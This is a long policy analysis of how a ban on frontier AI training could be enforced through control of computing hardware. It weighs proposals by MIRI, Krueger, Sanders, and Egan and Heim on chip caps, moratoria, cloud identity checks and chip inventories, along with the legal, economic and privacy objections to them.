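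A limit on the number of chips would also become less effective as chips became faster, so the draft restricts research into better AI chips as well. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), another MIRI paper, suggests surveillance and on-site inspection to check that factories keep to a cap. These methods could also confirm that factories make only authorised designs.

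A halt to production is easier to check than a cap, because inspectors don't have to count the chips leaving the factory. The same paper lists satellite images and electricity monitoring as ways to confirm that a plant has shut down. MIRI's supplement to the book says a halt would be simple to impose, with light monitoring of a few suppliers to prevent secret production. In MIRI's draft agreement, production would stop at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. MIRI also mentions a ban on all new AI chips as an alternative if monitoring production and preventing smuggling were both infeasible.

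A halt on new chips would not change the breakout time on the day it begins, and existing chips would wear out slowly. Owners now retire chips after a few years largely because better ones are on sale. Without replacements, they would use the old ones for as long as they could.

Only destruction shortens that wait, and it would be expensive. Buying the 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 would cost $600 billion at $30,000 each, roughly the price of an H100 in the middle of that year. Many of those chips were worth less than an H100, but the figure leaves out chips sold since then and Krueger's mark-up. Governments have agreed to destroy valuable equipment before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed the warships that its members had to scrap, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities and destroyed most of them under international verification.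 However, neither treaty took away something that a large share of the public used every day.

Destroying all AI chips would make inspection simpler, because any working cluster would be a violation and inspectors wouldn't have to work out what it was computing. But it would also make hidden chips more valuable. A government that secretly kept 10,000 H100s could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 292 days, knowing that no rival could quickly match it. Krueger accepts that any effort to destroy the chips "is bound to miss something", and that it works less well the longer governments wait.

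### The Data Center Moratorium Act

The version that has come closest to becoming law is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate as S. 4214 on 25 March 2026. It would ban building new AI data centres and upgrading existing ones, but it would leave existing chips in place.

A site counts as an AI data centre under the bill if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It also counts if its power capacity or peak load exceeds 20 megawatts and it either has liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. At Epoch AI's figure of nearly 1.4 kilowatts per H100, 20 megawatts supports about 14,000 of these chips, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about seven months.

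The ban would last until Congress passed laws on a long list of subjects and expressly ended it. Those laws would require federal officials to approve AI products before release. They would also have to give workers a share of the economic gains and include policies to prevent AI from displacing them. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would need the consent of local communities and would have to create union jobs.

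The bill would also prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Few if any countries have such laws, so American suppliers would at first lose nearly all their foreign customers for this hardware. They could not equip new data centres at home either. Together these two rules would remove much of the demand for new American chips, although the bill does not limit chip production.

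*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the announcement from Sanders's office, lists the safety of humanity among the bill's aims, alongside jobs, utility prices and the environment, and presents the export ban as a way to stop a global race. Preventing a breakout is not the bill's main purpose. The Energy Department would have to report on each data centre's water use, noise and wages, among other things, and could inspect sites and issue subpoenas. The reports would not have to cover the number of chips or what they compute. A company that already had 100,000 H100s could keep training with them, and the bill would not lengthen the 29 days it needs. Krueger describes his own proposal as going beyond Sanders's moratorium.

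Neither chamber has passed the bill. LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) lists it as pending in the Senate Commerce Committee, with Sanders as its only sponsor. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's House version, introduced on 24 June, went to the Energy and Commerce and Foreign Affairs committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026). Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Gioino's *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026) reports that Sanders plans to try again that month, when he will have a Senate majority behind him. A new bill would still need President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

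Support has grown since the midterm elections of November 2026, when voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). Later that month, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium (Times Republican, 2026, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*). Josh Hawley became the first Republican senator to back one. His office said he wants it to last until Congress guarantees that electricity rates will not rise (Washington Examiner, reprinted in VoteWiser, *Josh Hawley*).

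This coalition may have little to do with training limits. Hawley's stated reason for a moratorium would disappear if data centres had to pay for their own power, even if they were training larger models than before. The economist Matt Hasan, quoted in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), agrees that AI companies should not pass their infrastructure costs on to households, but calls a national moratorium "a blunt and economically costly response". He also doubts that everyone who wants the companies held to account would vote to stop construction.

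### MIRI's reply, and what would count as proof

Researchers at MIRI accept that destroying chips would lengthen breakout time if training methods did not improve. They reject it as a general policy because they think governments can track chips and verify their use, so they doubt the extra time is worth losing every service that runs on those chips. They rely instead on "strong verification tools accompanied by political will for enforcement" to stop a state that breaks out.

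Under the draft, if the coalition's technical body decides that its methods cannot show what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. A trial in which a team hid a large training run from inspectors would be good evidence for invoking that rule. But the rule only addresses secret cheating. A government that has expelled the inspectors can switch the chips back on, so having switched them off hardly delays its breakout.

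MIRI would therefore accept evidence about how chips are used, gathered from resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and reruns of the work that owners declare. Krueger's argument instead calls for evidence that the hardware is gone, such as closed factories and destroyed chips. He does not say what would persuade him that supervised chips are safe. A clean inspection record could hardly persuade him, because it would show only how a government behaved while it was still cooperating.

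Chips that other states could disable by withdrawing permission would answer much of his objection. MIRI's draft lists remote deactivation among the methods its inspectors might use, but says current chips are too insecure for such controls to be reliable. Until better controls exist, the case for leaving large stocks of chips in place depends on other governments being willing to act within weeks.

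## The case against denying access

MIRI and Krueger disagree about how many AI chips should exist, but both would stop people from buying large numbers of them and using them freely. Some researchers who accept limits on training would rather let people rent chips under supervision. Other critics reject the ban itself or think its drawbacks are too great, and better supervision would not change their minds.

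### Why a rented chip is easier to control than a sold one

The case for supervised access comes largely from Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, and Janet Egan, then at Harvard. In 2023, American export controls barred sales of the best AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on the same chips over the internet from cloud providers. A bill in Congress would have banned this too.

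Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, opposed a blanket ban. They argued that a seller cannot take back an exported chip or control what the buyer does with it, and that the buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster. A cloud provider, by contrast, keeps the chip in its own building, knows from its billing records how much computing each customer has used, and can cut a customer off at any time.

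Two months later, Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department, compared the two cases in more detail:

| What a government may want to control | Sold chip | Rented chip |
|---|---|---|
| Which countries get access | The first destination, but not resale | Yes, if the provider checks its customers |
| Who uses the chip | Only at the point of sale | Yes, through repeated identity checks |
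| What the user does with it | No | Partly, because the provider can see how much computing the customer uses |
| Whether use can continue | No | Yes, the provider can restrict or end access |

The last row matters most for a training ban, because officials who learn that a customer is halfway through a forbidden run can have the provider end it the same day. If the trainer owned the chips, officials would first have to find the building and get inside.

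Heim and Egan also gave a strategic reason to keep chip rental legal. A country that cannot rent American chips will work harder to make its own or rent from places with fewer rules, and the United States will then know less about what that country is training. They were writing about export controls and oversight, and did not argue for a general ban on frontier training.

Egan and Heim's position is closer to MIRI's than it first appears, because MIRI's draft might in effect turn some owners of small clusters into cloud customers. The main difference is who may hold chips. MIRI would keep all but the smallest groups of chips in inspected sites, whereas Egan and Heim would not restrict ownership and would make cloud providers responsible for knowing their largest customers.

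### How identity checks would work

Know-your-customer rules for computing would follow those in banking, which require banks to establish who their clients are and report suspicious ones. The government would set a threshold in FLOP, and cloud providers would use the hours each customer had rented and the speed of the chips to estimate the most it could have computed. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would have cost about $350 million at the 2023 cloud price of $5 an hour.

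A customer approaching the threshold would have to prove its identity. Egan and Heim suggest that the provider collect the company's registration documents, the names of its directors, and personal details of its "beneficial owners", meaning anyone who owns at least a quarter of the company or exercises substantial control over it. The provider would check these against government registries and sanctions lists. It would also ask what the computing was for and whether the customer planned to sublet any of it.

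The checks would continue after the contract began. If a customer said it was running a chatbot but its usage looked like training, the provider would investigate. The provider would also report customers who matched a high-risk profile, such as those with untraceable funding, and the government could order it to stop serving them. Heim and Egan propose automatic warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. Anyone who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

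These checks were designed for very large customers and would be harder to carry out under a stricter ban. A customer renting 10,000 H100s needs 292 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a warning at 80 per cent of that total leaves the provider 58 days to act. The same customer would reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 70 hours, and the warning would leave the provider 14 hours. Under a ban at that level, the provider would have to complete its checks before supplying any chips.

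A lower threshold would also cover many more customers. Heim and Egan were reassured that anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, which would scrutinize such a large order. But 512 H100s can perform 10^24 operations in 57 days for about $3.5 million, so a violator could complete a run of that size without placing an order large enough to require negotiation. Checking every customer of that size would cost more. Financial crime rules in banking apply to all customers, and complying with them cost an estimated $56.7 billion in the United States and Canada in 2022.

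### What identity checks miss

A company that trains on its own chips has no cloud provider to check it. Egan and Heim suggested that big technology firms keep the same records on their own computing, but thought the government would probably need new legal authority to require this. The firms would also be reporting on themselves. This is a large gap in a training ban, because the firms with the most chips are best able to break it.

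A customer that fails the checks in one country can try a provider in another. Egan and Heim expected American rules to have wide effect at first because American companies owned most of the world's large data centres. But they warned that customers who valued privacy might move to providers elsewhere, and that American cloud companies might transfer their overseas data centres to foreign owners to escape the rules. As a remedy, they proposed a common international standard, backed if necessary by a threat to withhold chips.

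That threat shows how much supervised access relies on denial. A government or company that wants to avoid supervision will rent only if it cannot easily buy. If it can buy 100,000 chips of its own, no provider can cut it off.

Customers can also lie about who they are. Egan and Heim expected would-be trainers to use shell companies, as criminals have long done to hide money from banks. A developer could also divide its work among several providers so that each would see only a modest customer, much as some bank clients split their money into smaller amounts when banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day. Providers could compare customer lists using cryptography that reveals only the names they share, although American antitrust law may limit such cooperation. Splitting would work better for the experiments and data generation that precede a training run than for the run itself,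 which needs fast links between chips.

Banking also shows that such rules do little until someone enforces them. American regulators did not enforce the reporting law between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

Identity checks are therefore most useful against companies and private groups that need to use someone else's chips. They are much weaker against a state, which can order a provider on its own territory to keep serving a customer. The disagreement over supervision and denial is mostly factual, and the most important question is how many potential violators could get their own chips. Evidence that most would have to rent them would strengthen Egan and Heim's case considerably.

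### Lost benefits

Critics of the ban itself object first to what it would prevent. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill would outlaw superintelligence, which it defines as AI that either matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks or is able to disempower humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules.

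Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called the ban a "profound mistake" on the day it was announced. In ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), he argued that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific discoveries, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He described the benefits as already tangible and many of the worst risks as speculative, and wanted safety research to proceed alongside the development of stronger systems. Castro was criticizing the bill and did not discuss chips, but his objection grows stronger as enforcement improves, because a ban that people can easily evade prevents fewer of the benefits.

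MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that the world would forgo beneficial AI capabilities and that industry and financial markets would bear costs. MIRI answers that people could continue to use existing models and that medical technology might be exempt.

An exemption for medical technology answers only part of Castro's objection. It helps a company that wants to train a model to read scans, but does little for people who expect the largest gains to come from general systems that can work on any scientific problem, because the ban is meant to stop those systems. The halt might also last for decades, and some patients would die without treatments that faster AI progress might have found in time.

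Some of this dispute is factual, and better evidence could show how much medical research gains from each new generation of models and how likely those models are to escape control. But two people could agree on the figures and still disagree about whether patients should wait to reduce a risk to everyone. Castro puts the burden of proof on those who want to stop development, while MIRI thinks a 10 per cent chance of extinction is reason enough to stop.

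Castro also warned that China would keep developing AI and take the lead. MIRI largely agrees that this would happen if a ban bound only the United States, and estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. MIRI's plan therefore requires China to join. Sanders and Casar would tell the US government to seek international agreements, but an American ban could take effect before any other country had signed one. If China then refused to sign, the United States would face the situation Castro warned about.

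### Power over the chips

Whoever controls access to AI chips could favour allies and punish critics. Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the main risks of governing AI through its hardware, and MIRI acknowledges that centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers could all help an authoritarian government.

The objection looks especially strong from outside the United States and China. Under MIRI's approval rules, a French laboratory would need both countries' consent for any sizeable training run. France's AI Commission has objected to much milder rules. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) quote its complaint that President Biden's executive order, which mainly required reports, contributed to "reinforcing American dominance". They also expected five countries that were building AI industries (France, Saudi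 Arabia, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) to be reluctant to join an American-led system of control.

MIRI replies that unrestrained development would concentrate power even more. If a company built a superintelligence that did what it was told, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. A ban would give governments time to build institutions that could prevent this. Sen. Bernie Sanders makes a more political version of the argument. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* presents the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control.

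The reply is persuasive only if someone could soon build a superintelligence and control it. MIRI itself thinks developers are not on course to solve the control problem, in which case nobody would gain lasting power from winning the race. Critics who think superintelligence is far off will object that the ban would give two governments real power now to prevent a concentration of power that might never occur. The reply is more persuasive for systems short of superintelligence, which a few companies could control and which might still give them great economic and political influence.

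Which path would concentrate power more is a factual question, but it is very hard to answer in advance. People who make the same forecast may still differ on whether they would rather depend on two governments or on a handful of companies. The comparison also leaves out supervised access, which would let governments learn about the largest customers and cut them off, but would not give them a general say over who may own chips.

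### Privacy and trade secrets

Bernabei and colleagues ask who would inspect private computing, what information the inspectors would collect and how they would keep it safe. They expect companies to resist monitoring built into chips even if it revealed nothing private. They cite a 2016 dispute in which the FBI demanded Apple's help to open a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple fought the demand in court, but the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a judge could decide. The case left open whether the government could force a company to help in this way.

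They suggest that monitoring collect very little, such as whether a run has passed the compute threshold or a snapshot of the model's parameters, and never the training data. Even a snapshot might alarm developers, since a model's parameters are among their most valuable secrets. But the largest companies may cooperate more readily than this suggests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for an international agency to oversee computing.

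Under MIRI's draft, officials would collect far more information, because they must see the code and data before they approve a run. A hospital group training a large model on patient records would have to let the coalition's technical staff examine those records. The draft includes safeguards, such as a log of who looked at what and a ban on inspectors taking away data or storage devices. But inspectors could still remember a clever training method, and some of them would come from a rival power.

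Identity checks are much less intrusive, because a provider can perform most of them with billing records and documents that customers already give their banks. This is probably the clearest advantage of supervised access over MIRI's plan. However, the evidence is weaker, since a bill shows how much computing a customer did but does not prove what it was for. How much privacy to give up for stronger evidence is a question of values, although technology that could prove more about how computing was used and reveal less about customers would make the choice easier.

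### Property and the powers of American agencies

Owners of AI chips have paid enormous sums for them and would expect compensation if a government took them. In the United States, the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay a fair price when it takes private property for public use. MIRI suggests that the government could take chips on these terms to consolidate them. It would not have to buy most of them, because large data centres could remain privately owned and be inspected.

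A company that built a data centre to train frontier models could object that, although it keeps the building and the chips, it can no longer use them for the purpose for which it bought them. It could still sell inference, perhaps at a lower profit. American courts often allow regulations that reduce the value of property without requiring the government to pay, so the company might receive nothing. Congress could choose to compensate it anyway, which could settle this objection but not the objections about power or liberty.

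A separate legal problem is that American agencies have only the powers Congress gives them. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to propose rules, under an emergency economic powers law, requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. That law deals with threats from abroad, so it is a poor basis for policing an American company that trains models on its own chips in the United States. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic and political significance. A ban on frontier training would almost certainly be such a matter.

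These limits make it hard for a president to impose chip denial by order, but Congress could still impose it by law. MIRI points out that Congress amended the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. A similar law could require owners to register their chips and admit inspectors, though the Constitution would still protect the owners against unreasonable searches.

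### The "right to compute"

Some American campaigners want to make such rules harder to pass. They argue that people have a right to own and use computers for any lawful purpose, and that the government must justify each restriction. Taylor Barkley and Bryce Chinault of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, place this right in an American tradition that runs from the printing press to the personal computer. In *Right to Compute Explained*, they argue that governments should punish harmful conduct such as fraud rather than restrict computing power. They give the example of a family that needs special approval to run its home server because officials consider it too powerful.

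No serious proposal today would deny ordinary people access to computing. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments exempt small-scale AI computing and all computing unrelated to AI. MIRI's 16-chip limit is far above what an ordinary household owns.

Barkley and Chinault concede that California's SB 1047, a failed bill that would have regulated models by the compute used to train them, was aimed only at the largest developers. But they fear that a government that has set one limit will find it easier to set a lower one. MIRI's own text gives them some support, since it allows for a lower cluster limit, and MIRI warns that improving methods could eventually make consumer computers dangerous. MIRI says that monitoring those computers would be morally undesirable and proposes restricting AI research partly to avoid it, but a defender of the right to compute may consider a limit on research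 no better than a limit on computers.

The movement has won one state law, Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which allows the state to restrict lawful private computing only where this is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The law applies to state and local government and does not affect federal law, so it could not block a national training ban. It could make it harder for Montana to add its own chip rules.

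Other states have moved more slowly. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators, offers a model *Right to Compute Act* with much the same test. New Hampshire's House passed a version in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026), and it did not become law. An Ohio House committee approved an amended bill on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025). South Carolina legislators have also introduced a bill.

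The principle behind these laws is a value judgment about who should have to justify themselves when the evidence is unclear. Evidence still matters, because Barkley and Chinault would accept a narrow restriction that served a compelling purpose. Preventing human extinction would surely qualify if the danger were real. Montana's requirement that the purpose "cannot be achieved through less restrictive means" would be harder to meet. Under such a rule, a government that wanted to keep chips out of private hands would have to show why identity checks and inspections were not enough.

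## Whether chips inside a ban's territory can be found and counted

To restrict AI chips even mildly, a government first has to know where they are. That should be easiest in states that have joined the ban, where the police can demand records and enter buildings. But each member government has to find chips that people inside its borders haven't declared, and the other members have to check that it isn't hiding chips of its own. Officials in Beijing, for example, may give little weight to evidence that satisfies the police in Texas.

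### The chips that already exist

Google held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The world's total was therefore near 20 million. The capacity sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page of findings from late 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If the world's total has also grown 2.5-fold a year, it is now around 50 million, but this is an extrapolation and nobody has counted the chips.

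A few well-known companies own most of this capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips. Customs records indicate that since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. If those two countries agreed to a ban, their own police could reach about four-fifths of the known stock.

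The remaining chips, about 24 per cent of the total and nearly 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, are more of a problem. They belonged to xAI, smaller cloud companies and a mixed group that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* labels "Other". The figures also leave out unsold inventory.

A chip register would have to name users as well as owners. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but both companies rented nearly all of them. A register of owners alone would list those chips under Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the other companies that rent them out, so an inspector could not use it to find out who was training on them.

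Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its estimates on company earnings, analysts' estimates and press reports, and most of its 90 per cent intervals span a factor of about two. Such estimates can show where a search should start, but they are too imprecise to reveal missing chips. If the total could be anywhere from 15 million to 25 million, a loss of 1 per cent would go unnoticed. An actual count would have to come from the companies' own records and from people checking serial numbers in data centres.

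### How size affects detection

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives MIRI researchers' view of how hard it would be to find clusters of different sizes. The table shows this view alongside the power that H100s would draw, at nearly 1.4 kilowatts each including servers and cooling, and the largest training run each cluster could finish in nine months at 40 per cent utilisation.

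| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Largest nine-month run | How hard to find, in MIRI's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 9 × 10^26 FLOP | Easy |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 9 × 10^25 FLOP | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | Unclear |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | 9 × 10^23 FLOP | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP | Likely to be challenging |

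MIRI thinks intelligence services could probably find the clusters they would need to find to enforce a training limit of 10^26 FLOP. It doesn't know whether they could do so for a limit of 10^25, and it expects the search to become difficult at about the cluster size they would need to detect under its own limit of 10^24. These judgements aren't based on tests.

The power figures will also become outdated. Epoch AI estimates that leading chips double their computation per watt roughly every 2.7 years. After one doubling, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents built from the newer chips would draw about as much power as a cluster of 5,000 does now. It would need fewer chips, too. One of Google's seventh-generation TPUs already does the work of about 2.3 H100s, so 44 of them are equivalent to about 100 H100s.

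### What each kind of evidence shows

Satellite images are the most useful evidence for a foreign government, because it needs nobody's permission to take them. A site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents usually covers a lot of ground, has its own electrical substation and gives off enough heat to show in infrared. Epoch AI, which has no inspection powers, has tracked the growth of the world's largest sites, from 80,000 H100-equivalents at Google's Papillion data centre in August 2024 to 300,000 at New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, in June 2025. It also estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site. Its catalogue of large data centres covers only a minority of the world's AI computing capacity, though an intelligence agency could presumably cover more.

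A data centre's power use is harder to disguise than its building. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city and needs large transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. An owner could bury the lines, but the digging would be slow and visible. A better disguise is a site with another plausible reason to use so much power. MIRI's draft suggests sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a secret data centre, and treating desalination plants with the same suspicion. Governments may share electricity data fairly willingly, since it reveals less than most intelligence does.

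Satellite images and power monitoring don't help much with small clusters. MIRI rates satellite images as only somewhat useful at 1,000 H100-equivalents and of no use at 100, and it gives power monitoring no role at 1,000 or below. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a survey of inspection methods, adds that searchers would struggle to find data centres that are underwater, or others that are well hidden and kept secret. Heat and power use also reveal only chips that are running, so monitoring them would miss even ten thousand chips stored in a warehouse.

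Sales records can reveal chips that their owners haven't registered. Under MIRI's plan, governments would collect several years of these records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo, then compare the buyers with the registered owners. A company that bought 4,000 chips and declared 3,000 would have to explain the difference. The records should also reveal some government projects, because even a classified programme probably bought its chips from an ordinary supplier. Foreign inspectors could check samples of the records without seeing every sale.

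A sales record names only the first buyer. If that buyer resold the chips for cash, there is no further record to follow, and smuggled chips may have changed hands several times. Comparing records from both ends of a sale can still show that something is wrong. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An investigator could start from a discrepancy like that, but it doesn't show which building the chips are in.

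*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends watching purchases of data centre components as well as chips, since a secret project has to buy both. Even openly reported spending can look odd, such as in the survey of inspection methods' example of an AI company that says it spent a billion dollars on computing for weather simulations.

Interviews can reveal undeclared data centres because many people are needed to build and run them. The electricians, cooling engineers and hardware dealers who worked on such a site know it exists, and most have no stake in keeping it secret. MIRI considers interviews very useful to a domestic government for clusters as small as 100 H100-equivalents, but only somewhat useful to foreign inspectors, whatever the cluster's size. Foreign inspectors could interview only a sample of people, and a government hiding a data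 centre would have many ways to keep its engineers quiet.

Mandatory reporting is the cheapest method, and it is all a government needs for honest owners. It also makes hiding a cluster an offence in itself, so prosecutors need not prove that anyone used it for forbidden training. MIRI also rates reporting very useful for international checks, for clusters of every size down to 16 chips. That rating seems generous, because a government that is hiding chips will leave them off the list it hands over. Other governments can use the list mainly to compare it with better evidence.

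Finding and counting chips ultimately requires physical inspections. Once inside, inspectors will recognise a large data centre by its server racks and cooling equipment, so the hard part is choosing which buildings to inspect. Inspectors can also compare a data centre with its plans, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the design of nuclear plants. This could reveal a hidden room full of undeclared chips.

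Domestic police can still use most of their best tools to find a cluster of 100 chips. They can offer to buy the chips, pose as dealers to catch illegal buyers, question repair shops and search premises. A foreign government can't find a cluster that small with satellites or power data, so it depends on sales records, black-market intelligence, whistleblowers and whatever inspections the agreement allows. A ban with a low limit on cluster size could therefore work well against private violators and still leave the US and Chinese governments each unsure whether the other is complying.

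### Counting new chips

New chips are easier to count, because nearly all of them pass through a few factories on the way to their owners.

| Step | Who does it | What inspectors could count |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, with about half of all AI chips sold by late 2025 and over 66 per cent of their computing capacity | Nothing yet, but the design shows what to look for later |
| Logic fabrication | TSMC, with around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips | Silicon wafers going in, and working and faulty chips coming out |
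| High-bandwidth memory | Mostly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Memory stacks, and who bought them |
| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | Finished AI chips, by serial number |
| Server assembly | Dell, HPE, Supermicro, Lenovo and others | Chips in each server, and where it goes |

Designing an advanced AI chip takes a year or more, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The designer then sends the chip's layout to the factory, which makes the logic chips, the part that does the arithmetic, on silicon discs 30 centimetres across. In 2025 most AI chips came from versions of a single TSMC process that perhaps two or three plants could run. TSMC combines the logic chip with high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data quickly, and server makers install the finished chips in servers.

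MIRI would begin monitoring at the memory and logic factories and follow each chip until it was installed in a declared data centre. Packaging looks like the best place for the main count, because an earlier count would include parts that turn out to be faulty, and after packaging the chips spread out among many server makers and their customers.

The earlier counts are still useful as a check. Suppose each chip needs one logic chip and eight memory stacks. If the memory makers have delivered eight million stacks and the packaging plant reports 950,000 finished chips, then 400,000 stacks should be in storage or scrapped. If they aren't, somebody may have packaged 50,000 chips elsewhere. To hide that many, a cheat would have to falsify the records of at least two companies in ways that matched.

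Reporting working chips as scrap is the obvious way to hide them, because every factory produces some scrap and an outsider cannot easily tell how much is normal. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. If a plant with that output secretly sold 1 per cent of its chips and reported them as faulty, 8,000 would disappear in three months. They would be equivalent to about 20,000 H100s and could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under five months. Inspectors would have to count the rejects and watch the plant destroy them.

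A register that recorded chips only when the owner switched the server on would also miss all those not yet in use. Nvidia and other suppliers often record a sale when they deliver to a server maker, and the server may not be running in its owner's data centre until weeks or months later. At present rates of production, millions of chips could be in transit or in storage at any time.

Inspectors would also watch the machines that make the chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Each weighs about 165 tons, so it is far easier to track than the chips. Some of the same factories also make phone chips, but inspectors could tell the two kinds apart because current AI chips carry much more high-bandwidth memory and have circuits specialised for multiplying matrices.

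This depends on getting inspectors into the factories, and most of TSMC's are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The United States and China would have to settle whose inspectors could enter a Taiwanese plant and on whose authority. China would also have to open its own factories, because Huawei's chips, which accounted for roughly 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025, come from a separate chain of suppliers.

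If governments solved that problem, they could probably count new chips well enough to enforce a ban on training above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, but they would still need a good count of the old ones.

### Why 99 per cent may not be enough

Suppose that inspectors account for 99 per cent of a stock of ten million H100-equivalents. The missing 100,000 could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. If the stock grows to 50 million and inspectors still account for 99 per cent, the missing 500,000 could finish the same run in six days.

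Inspectors therefore have to limit the number of missing chips, not their share of the stock. A nine-month run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 10,800 H100s. To be sure that fewer than that were missing from a stock of 50 million, inspectors would have to account for all but one in 4,600. For a 10^24 FLOP run of the same length, which takes 108 chips, they would have to account for all but one in 460,000. Probably no inventory of privately owned goods could be that exact.

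This is a worst-case estimate, though, because it counts every missing chip as if one violator had it. Many will have burned out and been thrown away, or will never have existed because a clerk typed 80 instead of 8. A thousand universities that each mislaid a hundred chips would also add up to 100,000, but nobody could train a frontier model on those chips without first gathering them. Inspectors need to know how many missing chips a single group could control. One dealer who cannot explain 5,000 missing chips is a much greater worry than 5,000 unrelated one-chip errors.

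A useful count would list the size of each gap and who owns the missing chips, as well as the total number missing. It would also have to be kept up to date after the first inventory, because chips harmlessly scattered one year could be in one warehouse the next.

### How earlier treaties counted

Arms-control treaties show that rival governments can count each other's weapons, but AI chips are harder to count because there are thousands of times more of them. START I limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers each. An inspector could check an individual missile against a list, and a single missing one would matter but would not upset the balance.

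Several of those treaties, including START I, also barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites and other means of monitoring from a distance. A chip agreement could copy that rule, which would help monitor the large data centres that satellites can see.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a closer precedent for monitoring chip factories. For thirteen years, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile plants, weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile and in some cases X-ray it. They did not need to go inside, because a missile is too big to carry out by hand. MIRI concedes that chips are harder to monitor, since their function and power are difficult to judge from the outside, and that inspectors would have to work inside the plant.

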